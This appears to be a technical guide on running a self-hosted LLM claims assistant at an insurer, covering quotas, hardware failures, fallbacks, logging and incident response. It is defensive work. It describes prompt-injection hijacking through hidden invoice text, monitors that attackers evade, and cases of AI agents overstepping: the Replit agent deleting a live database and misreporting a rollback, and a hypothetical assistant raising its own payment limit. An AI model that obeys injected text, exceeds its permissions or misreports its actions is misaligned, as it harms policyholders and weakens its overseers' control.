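Suppose a handler asks 100 questions a day, each with a 6,000-token prompt and a 300-token reply. That comes to 600,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens a day, and the insurer allows her about three times as much. The insurer runs its own server and pays no per-token bill, so it uses the prices from the Fill and Squeeze paper as an internal rate, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens.

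| | Handler | Policyholder | Analyst, evenings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt | 32,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Longest reply, including reasoning | 2,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Requests at once | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Most cache held | 22 GB | 3 GB | 33 GB |
| Input per day | 2 million tokens | 200,000 tokens | 40 million tokens |
| Output per day | 100,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
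| Largest daily cost | $1.15 | $0.13 | $21.50 |

A hostile handler, or a thief with her stolen key, can therefore cost the insurer at most

2 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $1.50 = $1.15 a day

With a limit of ten requests a minute instead, the same person could send 14,400 requests a day. At 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens each, those requests would cost $936, assuming the server could process them all. To enforce the quota exactly, the gateway has to deduct each request's largest possible cost before admitting it and refund the unused part afterwards.

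Lost capacity matters more than the internal bill. If the engine generates 30 tokens a second for each request, a 2,000-token reply takes 67 seconds. The handler's quota covers 50 such replies, and she can run two at a time, so she could occupy an eighth of her engine's cache for about half an hour a day. The analyst's four thousand files, at an average of 20,000 tokens each, would take two evenings to process.

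The quotas limit each person's use, but together they allow far more than the server can hold. If eight of the 200 handlers reached their limits, they would nearly fill the cache. The gateway therefore also adds up the largest size each running request could reach and makes new requests wait when the total reaches 90% of the cache. Short questions go first, but a long request that has waited two minutes gets the next free space.

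For the whole department, an alarm is better than a hard cap. Ordinary use by 200 handlers costs about $69 a day, and full use of every quota would cost $230. An alarm at $100 would alert the insurer to a runaway program or several stolen keys without locking out the handlers.

On the policyholders' engine, about 61 accounts at their limits would fill the cache, but each would use up its daily output quota in 11 minutes. An attacker would therefore need about 2,600 accounts to block the website for an eight-hour day, or fewer on a busy day, when honest users already fill part of the cache. The insurer should attach the quota to the policy, not the login, so that an attacker can't get more capacity by opening more accounts.

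## Keeping the service running when hardware or a supplier fails

Quotas stop one user from using all of an engine's capacity, but an engine can also fail when nobody is misusing it. A GPU may break, a datacenter may lose its cooling, or an outside supplier's service may go down. The insurer's two engines share one server, so a single server fault can take both down.

### How often GPU servers fail

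The best-known failure figures come from training, not serving. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each. The average time between interruptions for one server was therefore

(2,048 × 54) / 419 ≈ 264 days

Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

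Newer figures are of the same order of magnitude. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on another Meta job, or one per server every 435 days. GPU memory faults were the most common cause. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 63 eight-GPU servers in 2025, or one per server every 204 days. The rate assumed in the insurer's threat register, one failure per server per year, is close enough to these figures.

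Servers vary widely around the average. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators withheld a server from large jobs. Some of those decisions were precautions, but a company with a single server can't assume that server is average.

Availability depends on repair time as well as on the failure rate:

availability = F / (F + R)

where F is the average time between failures and R the average time to repair one. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used this formula for a university system with 1,056 GPUs. Repairs took 0.88 hours on average for servers with A100 GPUs and 2.2 hours for those with the newer H100, and availability came to 99.4% and 99.3%. These values are probably too low, because the researchers assumed that every critical error stops a server. About 95% of the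 H100 errors were memory-access errors, which a user's faulty program can also cause.

If the insurer's server failed every 264 days and took 2.2 hours to repair, it would be available 99.97% of the time. If the insurer had to wait three days for a new GPU, availability would fall to 98.9%, or about 98 hours of downtime a year. A contract that guarantees next-day replacement parts is therefore worth more to the insurer than a somewhat more reliable server.

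### Why serving fails differently

Thousands of GPUs work together on a training job, so one faulty GPU can force the whole job to restart. *LUMEN* (2026) explains that in serving, losing one worker process stops the group of GPUs that run a copy of the model together. Any other copies of the model keep working.

Serving engines also restart far more often than their hardware breaks. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks among about 150 engines in an NVIDIA cluster, or one per engine every 3.3 days. It identifies only three episodes of GPU faults, although the cause of 1,319 restarts remained ambiguous. The median engine was back after 3.5 minutes.

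Software also caused most of the serious incidents at Microsoft. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 incidents from April to June 2025 and attributed about 60% to the inference engine, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. Faulty servers caused only about six. Hardware will cause a larger share of outages at the insurer, which, unlike Microsoft, can't move work to other servers before a hardware fault becomes a serious incident.

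Saereesitthipitak and colleagues shortened restarts by keeping a second engine ready on the same GPUs, sharing the first engine's copy of the weights. The second engine took over in under 7 seconds. The method uses 4 to 8 GiB of memory per GPU, which would shrink the cache of each of the insurer's engines by 10–19%, and it doesn't help when the GPU itself fails. Without the second engine, restarts at NVIDIA's rate would leave each engine down for about six and a half hours a year, a few minutes at a time. The insurer can tolerate that, but it needs the cache on the morning after a storm.

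### Wrong results without an error

A faulty chip may also keep running but produce wrong results without any indication from the hardware, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines as silent data corruption. Meta (2025) often traces it to defects in the silicon and estimates about one fault per thousand devices. In the training job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, seven servers caused 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days.

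At Meta's rate, the chance that one of the insurer's eight GPUs has such a fault is about 0.8%. That is small, but a chip with the fault could give handlers wrong answers for months. The error-correcting memory that guards against bit flips, deliberate or not, would miss it because the error arises in the arithmetic, not in stored data. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that flipping a single high-order bit during a medical model's calculations changed its text for 85% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly. Changed text isn't always wrong, and flipping a low-order bit would matter less.

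Known-answer tests can find chips that compute wrong results. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. It also runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work, and these cover the fleet within days. Salpekar and colleagues run the same short training job several times with identical data and look for the server whose result differs.

The insurer can do something similar at night by taking one engine out of service and having each GPU perform the same calculations. Fixed batch sizes and deterministic routines prevent ordinary rounding differences. A program then compares every bit of each GPU's results with stored reference results and with the other GPUs' results. The insurer has to record new reference results after each driver or engine update.

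The test needs many repetitions with different data, including some while the GPU is hot, because a fault may appear only with certain values or at certain temperatures. If a faulty GPU makes an error in 1% of test runs, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. One confirmed mismatch is reason enough to remove the GPU. GPUs that pass still need regular retesting because chips wear out.

### Power, cooling and the building

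In July 2026 a fault in the external grid cut power to part of a Google datacenter in the Netherlands. Cooling then failed, the rooms heated up quickly, and operators shut down servers, storage and switches to protect them. ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* reports that the disruption lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes. Google advises customers to spread their work over several zones, yet some of its own important services depended on the affected zone. The insurer should check that its backup power also runs the cooling, because GPU servers soon have to shut down without cooling, even if they have power.

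When backup generators are not allowed to run, only a copy of the service in another building can keep it available. In March, objects struck an Amazon datacenter in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. According to Divya (2026), in *Amazon AWS faces outage in UAE after fire at data facility*, both the main power and the backup generators stayed off while firefighters worked.

The other building should be far away. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), which uses an independent outage tracker, describes a May failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Lightning disturbed the power supply to the cooling systems, and rising temperatures forced shutdowns in two availability zones, which are supposed to fail independently. Distance matters especially to an insurer, because a storm that causes thousands of claims may also stop the datacenter that processes them.

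### When a supplier stops

Companies that rent models or servers depend on someone else to fix them when they fail. The durations below come from Financial Express, except for that of the Anthropic outage, which comes from Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*.

| Outage in 2026 | Duration | Reported cause or extent |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, West US, 7–8 February | 20 h 26 min | Power or cooling failure |
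| Azure, East US, 24 April | 11 h 52 min | Software bug or failed automation |
| Azure, West US 2, 29–30 May | 22 h 6 min | Lightning and loss of cooling |
| Anthropic, 24 August | 3 h 24 min | Four models and the API |
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | More than 12 h | Email, meetings and Copilot |

A second model from the same supplier would have been little help in August. On 22 September, Anthropic's *Claude Status* again listed several models with errors at once. A login failure can also cut an application off from a working model. On 30 September, Digital Trends' *Anthropic’s Claude is having a major breakdown today* reported that users still could not sign in after the first fix had restored most existing chats.

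A company can also lose a supplier for reasons its engineers can't fix. OpenRouter removed three model hosts after Dragos found leaked prompts, and anyone who depended on one of them through OpenRouter had to find another. Political decisions can also cut off a supplier. IBTimes Singapore's *Claude Back Online After Outage* mentions a post in which President Trump announced that the United States would stop using Anthropic's technology. After a withdrawal, a fallback has to last until the company has tested and installed a permanent replacement, rather than the one day needed for an outage. One advantage of self-hosting is that the insurer's downloaded weights continue to work whatever their developer does.

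### The availability sum

The claims assistant needs a model, a gateway and retrieval at the same time, so their availabilities multiply. Suppose the model is available 99.5% of the time, which corresponds to one failure every 264 days and an average repair of 32 hours. With the gateway and retrieval at 99.9% each, the application's availability is

0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9930

A year has 8,760 hours, so the assistant is down for about 61 of them. If the insurer adds a second, independent model source that is just as reliable, both are down together only 0.005 × 0.005 of the time:

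(1 − 0.005²) × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9980

This leaves about 18 hours of downtime a year, nearly all of it from the gateway and retrieval. A third model would cut that by another 13 minutes, while a second gateway could cut it by almost nine hours.

Adding a second source helps less than it would if the two were independent, which they rarely are. They may share a building, a network connection, a login service or a faulty software update. Even separate suppliers may have a common dependency. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by Microsoft's November outage, though this doesn't establish that their models stopped.

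| Share of the first model's downtime that also stops the second | Hours down per year |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| 20% | 26 |
| 50% | 39 |
| All | 61 |

Switching to the second source also takes time. If the first model's 44 hours of downtime came in outages as long as Anthropic's in August, there would be about 13 outages a year, and taking five minutes to switch each time would add about an hour of downtime a year. Before buying a second source, the insurer should list everything that both sources depend on, starting with the login service.

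### Falling back in stages

The insurer prepares four stages and uses the first one that still works.

| Stage | When it applies | Handlers have | Policyholders have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | A GPU or an engine fails | The usual model, with a queue | Short answers, or a callback |
| Second model | The server or the site is down | Answers about cover and deadlines | A callback form |
| Reduced features | No approved model is available | Document search without written answers | Fixed pages on common questions |
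| Manual work | Search or the gateway is down | A local copy of the manual, and the payment system | The telephone |

If one of an engine's four GPUs fails, two of the others can still hold the model, with 20 GB left for the cache, enough for about 15 short requests. More capacity requires a second server. In a simulation by Cui and colleagues, a 608-GPU job needed 5% more GPUs to maintain 99.9% availability, but a company with one server has to add a whole server. If it uses the analysts' experimental machine, it should reinstall the machine first, because untested software has run there.

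Not every task needs a second model. Without the assistant, each of the day's 70 payments takes eight minutes longer to prepare, which adds about nine hours of work across the department. Handlers can absorb that. But if 200 handlers each ask 100 questions a day and need two extra minutes to look up each answer, they lose about 667 hours a day. The second model should therefore answer questions and have no payment tool.

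The health check that triggers a switch has to request a real answer. Ranganathan and colleagues inferred from the many server errors in their incidents that monitoring gaps had let requests go to engines that could not serve them. The insurer already sends its engines a question with a known answer every minute. The gateway switches after three failures in a row and returns to the main model only after 30 minutes without an error, so that an unstable server doesn't cause constant switching.

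Repeating a question that was interrupted by a failure is harmless, but repeating an interrupted tool call could create a second payment. Each payment proposal therefore carries a unique number, which the payment system accepts only once.

### Why a substitute model needs its own tests

During an outage, people want an answer from any model that works, which is risky because hijacking rates differ about fortyfold between current models. A substitute may also invent more answers or format tool calls slightly differently. An attacker could exploit this by overloading the main model so that a weaker one reads a malicious invoice.

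The substitute must therefore pass the same tests in the complete application as the main model: the 59 hijacking scenarios, the 300 old claims questions and the questions that the documents can't answer. A substitute that fails only the hijacking scenarios can still be useful if it reads only the policy wordings and the claims manual, because the fraudster's text is in the uploaded files. If the substitute invents too many answers, the insurer should skip it and go straight to document search.

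If the substitute model belongs to an outside supplier, the gateway removes secrets from prompts, as it does for any outside service. The supplier may change the model with little notice, so the insurer repeats the tests every month.

The insurer also has to decide in advance what happens when a safety check stops working but the model keeps running. An engineer who has to decide during the outage, with 200 handlers waiting, may be tempted to bypass the check. If the guardrail on the policyholder website is down, the website should stop giving generated answers. If the account register is unavailable, nobody should be able to pay through the assistant.

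### A failover drill

Once a quarter, an engineer runs a drill by disconnecting the main server from the network for an hour on an ordinary working morning. Claims handlers know the month of the drill but not the day or time. A second engineer monitors live claims work and can end the drill at any time. The limits below are the insurer's own.

| What the drill checks | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Detection | An alarm reaches the engineer on duty within 4 minutes |
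| Switching | Handlers receive answers from the second model within 5 minutes |
| Capacity | 95% of replies begin within 10 seconds during the rest of the hour |
| Answers | At most 2 percentage points fewer correct than usual on 300 test questions |
| Permissions | Every attempt to propose a payment or open an uploaded file fails |
| Unfinished work | No payment proposal appears twice |
| Manual work | Five handlers without any assistant each complete a claim correctly |
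| Return | The main model comes back with its usual permissions, and the logs have no gap |

The permission test has to call the tools directly. If the tester only asks the substitute model to make a payment and the model refuses, the tester still doesn't know whether the payment system would have rejected the call.

The quarterly drill disconnects only the server, so it may miss a shared dependency even if it passes every time. Once a year the insurer therefore simulates the loss of the whole site, including the login service and the chat program engineers use to coordinate repairs. It runs this drill on a weekend, with volunteers and copies of real claims.

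If switching is too slow, the insurer can keep the fallback in use while it fixes the delay. If the substitute can open an upload or propose a payment, or if a payment appears twice, the insurer turns off automatic switching that day. Handlers then use document search during outages until the system passes the drill.

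## Detecting, containing and recovering from an incident

Handlers notice within minutes when an engine stops, but a false payment or a wrong deadline may stay hidden for weeks. By then the cache is empty and someone may have updated the model or the manual, so the insurer can reconstruct what happened only from what it recorded at the time.

### What to log

Each request gets a number that links the following records.

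| Record | Details | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Hashes of the weights and tokenizer; versions of the engine, system prompt and settings | Whether an error began with an update |
| Retrieval | Index version, document numbers, their order and a hash of each passage | What the model read, and whether anyone had changed it |
| Tool calls | The handler, the credential, the values sent, the result and any refusal | Who or what caused an action |
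| Guardrail decisions | Score, threshold, guardrail version and outcome | Whether a check missed something or was off |
| Memory | Every entry written or used, with its author | Whether an earlier conversation influenced this one |
| Engine | GPUs used, requests running at the same time, cache reuse, delays and memory errors | Whether the fault lay below the model |

Many companies lack these records when they need them, according to *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026). Saul, who runs the Amazon team that helps cloud customers with security incidents, warns of such evidence, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Saul gives no figures but lists logs of prompts and replies first among the records customers are missing.

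Storage is not the obstacle, because the 200 handlers' ordinary questions and replies take up only about half a gigabyte a day (about 126 million tokens at four bytes each).

### The risk in the logs themselves

The harder problem is that the logs contain the insurer's most sensitive data, including bank details, medical reports and every question its handlers ask. They can also help an attacker get further, as the access tokens in LiteLLM's gateway logs did in October.

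The insurer can reduce the risk without losing much evidence. The application removes passwords and keys before it writes a log entry. It replaces account numbers with a keyed hash, which shows that two payments went to the same account without revealing which one. The hash needs a key because a thief could otherwise hash every possible account number and compare the results. The log can identify each retrieved passage by only a document number and a hash, provided the insurer keeps the uploaded originals and the nightly versions of its index. Opening the full text of a conversation requires two people, and each access is recorded separately.

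Slow detection is a reason to keep logs for a long time. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists incidents that AI laboratories disclosed this year, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach by Gemini that Google took about four months to confirm. If the insurer deleted prompts after 90 days, it would have no prompts from the first month of an incident it discovered after four months. It therefore keeps the full text for 180 days and the other records for two years, subject to its legal department's approval. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the need for evidence with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident.

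The assistant must not be able to alter its own logs. Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work, so investigators should rely on what the database and the payment system recorded, not on the model's account of events. In a self-check for companies, the SANS Institute distinguishes between proving that nobody tampered with a file and finding no evidence of tampering. The insurer can get closer to proof by including in each log entry a hash of the entry before it and copying the latest hash to a separate system every hour. Anyone who changed an old entry would also have to change every later one, and the new hashes would no longer match the copy.

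Hidden text from an invoice is also in the logs, where it may hijack a language model that investigators use to search them.

### How much monitoring can achieve

In their February 2026 position paper on system-level threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should treat security failures in LLM applications as normal operating conditions. They think the main barrier to trustworthy use is a lack of system-wide monitoring, which better models will not fix. A hijacked assistant returns fluent text instead of the explicit error that conventional software often gives, so an investigator has to combine records from several components to see that anything is wrong.

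The paper covers 14 kinds of threat and lists the records that could reveal each one. For example, a document that dominates the search results of unrelated users may have been planted to attract searches. A sudden rise in near-duplicate documents may mean someone is poisoning the index. If the share of requests that reuse cached text falls from 40% to 2%, an attacker may be adding random characters to each request to make the engine repeat heavy computation.

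These signs are plausible, but Zhang and colleagues illustrate them with invented examples and give no detection or false-alarm rates. Other cases support the call for better records. Darktrace could not confirm how an attacker entered a customer's LiteLLM gateway because it had no server logs, and three model hosts learned of their breaches only when Dragos told them.

The evidence for automatic alarms is weaker. The paper suggests searching text for commands and fake separators, which resembles the detectors that attackers usually defeated in Nasr and colleagues' study. Guardrail models also missed nearly all of the runaway tool calls in Zhou and colleagues' study. The paper excludes conventional software flaws, so its scheme would not help much with a bug in the engine or a failing GPU.

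The insurer should therefore pay for complete logs first and expect less from alarms. It also has reason to doubt that monitoring is its main gap, because by its own figures, redesigning the payment tool cut the largest loss from one hijacked claim from €1 million to €2,500, with or without monitoring.

### What NIST found and plans to change

NIST came to a similar view of the gaps by asking practitioners. On 2 November it published Internal Report 8621, on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the term an executive order directs federal agencies to use for AI in official communications, as ExecutiveGov reports.

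According to ExecutiveGov, participants said that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. They also said that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several services. Investigators, they added, may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same input can produce different output, and suppliers may hold the evidence that investigators need. Participants therefore wanted contracts to guarantee notification and access to records.

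NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its incident response guide, which it last updated in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadlines. The report records practitioners' opinions and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told the workshop that it was still an open question which real incidents call for new guidance.

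### Agents that act unprompted and agents under attack

Guidance for AI developers arrived sooner, on 16 October, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

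The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. NIST, NSA and CISA count an attacker's instructions as instructions, so they exclude actions caused primarily by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. The definition covers the Replit agent's deletion of a live database during a code freeze, but not the insurer's payment fraud.

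| Event at the insurer | Attack on the assistant? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice leads to a false payment | Yes | No, an attacker directed it |
| The assistant finds an administrator's key and raises its own payment limit to finish a task | No | Yes |
| It tries to raise the limit, but the payment system refuses | No | Probably a near-miss |
| It tells a policyholder the wrong deadline | No | No, it broke no limit |

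Once the insurer knows the cause, it can choose the remedy. If the cause was an injection, it has to find the injected text and close the route by which it entered. An unprompted departure leaves no such text to remove, so the insurer has to restrict the agent or replace the model.

In the first hour, however, both cases may look like the same strange payment, and the insurer can distinguish them only by the retrieved text. It should therefore begin its response the same way in both. The *TechRadar* article also objects that the practices list the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network as layers to monitor, but omit the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. This omission matters more to the insurer than the definition, because its assistant can pay only with credentials that the insurer gave it.

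### The order of the response

1. Decide what kind of incident it is. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separate attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. An attack needs the security team first, while a malfunction needs engineers and experienced claims handlers. If the insurer can't tell, it assumes an attack until it has evidence otherwise.

2. Revoke credentials and tools before isolating machines. Unplugging a server doesn't cancel a key that someone has already copied. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness* cites a review of more than 750 major cyber incidents in which weaknesses in identity and access played a material part in nearly 90% of investigations. Few of those incidents need have involved an LLM, but the assistant depends on credentials too. Removing only the payment tool also lets handlers keep asking questions.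 Saul warns that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker, for example when stopping an agent halfway leaves corrupted data in other systems. The insurer needs a list of every key and service account, what depends on it, how to revoke it and who may decide to.

3. Isolate affected machines and preserve the evidence. Engineers cut the network connection but leave the power on, because switching a machine off erases its memory. They copy the logs, index, settings and GPU error counts before anyone restarts the engine. If an intruder may still control a machine, it gets no new keys.

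4. Roll back the model, the index and the agent's memory to a date before the first sign of trouble, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. Memory is easy to forget. Zhang and colleagues describe an invented medical agent that stores a false patient record and later recommends a dangerous dose because of it. At the insurer, the summaries that the assistant saves in claim files act as its memory, since a later search can return them.

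5. Retest before restarting. The National Law Review lists two checks from the agencies' practices. Engineers confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work, and then replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The insurer adds its 59 hijacking scenarios and 300 old claims questions.

6. Notify the people affected, the authorities and any company whose systems the attacker used along the way. Legal deadlines may start when the insurer learns of the incident, so the legal department joins at step 1, even though the full report comes last.

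### When an incident does not reproduce

An engineer who repeats a handler's question may get a good answer even though the handler got a bad one. The model may have picked different tokens at random, or a different load on the system may have changed the rounding in its calculations. The cached data that caused the error may be gone, or an editor may have corrected the document. If the model is rented, the supplier may have changed the version.

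One good answer therefore doesn't rule out an error. If an error occurs in 2% of runs, engineers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should also restore the original conditions one at a time, starting with the logged versions and passages, then the requests that ran alongside, then the same GPUs.

If the error still doesn't appear, they can compare many logged cases. If the wrong answers share a passage, a version, a machine or a neighbouring request, that points to a cause even if nobody can reproduce the fault. If that fails too, the insurer records the incident as unexplained, even if a restart seems to have fixed the problem, and either keeps the affected tool switched off or has a person check its output.

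### A drill: claims summaries turn subtly wrong

Once a year, an exercise leader plants a fault in a test copy of the claims application and runs recent claims through it. The response team receives the logs and the handlers' complaints as if they were real. The team knows that the cause is either a poisoned document, a cache fault, a model update or failing hardware.

| Cause | What the wrong summaries have in common | Replayed alone on the same GPUs | Replayed alone on other GPUs | What removes the error |
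|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document | A retrieved passage | Wrong | Wrong | Removing the passage |
| Cache fault | Certain requests running beside them | Right | Right | Turning off cache reuse |
| Model update | A date after the update | Wrong | Wrong | Restoring the old version |
| Failing hardware | A GPU | Wrong, at least sometimes | Right | Moving to other GPUs |

This year's logs contain a clue for each cause. On Thursday, the assistant for stalled claims moved to the handlers' engine, and the gateway started allowing an engine setting that the assistant needs. An editor changed the claims manual on Friday, a new model version went live on Monday evening, and a GPU reported a corrected memory error on Tuesday. The drill takes place on Wednesday.

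| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Three handlers report summaries that omit an item from a repair bill | Totals are €200 to €600 too low |
| 9:15 | The engineer on duty revokes the application's rights to save summaries and propose payments | No further wrong summary can enter a claim file |
| 9:30 | The team copies the evidence and leaves the engine running | Nothing rules out any of the four causes |
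| 10:00 | Handlers check 60 random summaries from before Monday's update and 60 from after it | 5 are wrong before and 6 after |
| 11:00 | An analyst compares the logs of the 11 wrong and 109 correct summaries | All 11 ran beside a request from the stalled-claims assistant, as did 14 correct ones |
| 12:00 | Engineers replay the 11 alone with an empty cache, 20 times each | All 220 replies are correct |
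| 13:00 | They replay the 11 on other GPUs, together with the logged traffic | 7 are wrong |
| 14:00 | They repeat this with cache reuse turned off | All 11 are correct |
| 15:00 | They block the new setting, restart the engine, turn cache reuse back on and replay the traffic | All 11 are correct, and the 300 old questions pass |
| 16:00 | The team lists the claims that need checking and drafts the notifications | About 330 summaries ran beside the suspect requests |

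By 10:00 the team can stop treating Monday's update as the most likely cause, because the errors began before it. The noon replays use the new model and the same retrieved passages, so their correct results rule out both the update and the manual. They don't rule out the hardware, because a GPU may fail only when it is hot or busy. The 13:00 replay rules out the hardware too, because the errors recur when the traffic moves to GPUs that weren't involved in the original fault.

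The pattern at 11:00 is very unlikely to be chance. If the wrong summaries were unrelated to the stalled-claims assistant's requests, the probability that all 11 would fall among the 25 summaries that ran beside one is about 1 in 260 million. But the assistant may be busiest when the whole engine is, so the pattern could still reflect general load. Turning off only the cache settles this. The engineers also use GRIEF's comparison of token probabilities to rule out rounding.

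If the engineer had restored last week's model, index and settings together at 9:15, the summaries would have improved and nobody would have known why. The insurer might then have kept the old model for months and allowed the harmful setting again the next time a developer asked for it. In a real incident, the team can restore everything to get handlers working again, as long as it investigates the fault on a copy.

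The assistant wrote about 1,600 summaries between Thursday and Tuesday. Handlers first check the 330 that ran beside the suspect requests, looking for text from other people's claims. Any such text would make the incident a disclosure of personal data as well as an error. None of the other 95 summaries in the sample was wrong, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.1%, or about 40 of the remaining 1,270. Handlers therefore also check all the remaining summaries that led to a payment. In a real incident, the insurer would pay each policyholder the missing amount and explain the mistake.

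The drill also exposes a weakness in the monitoring. Every minute, the insurer runs a test that sends a question with a known answer. This test passed throughout because the question is too short to reuse much cached text. The insurer adds a second test, run every five minutes, that uses a full-length claim summary with a known result. At the sample's error rate of 11 in 120, the new test would have a 90% chance of revealing the fault within two hours.
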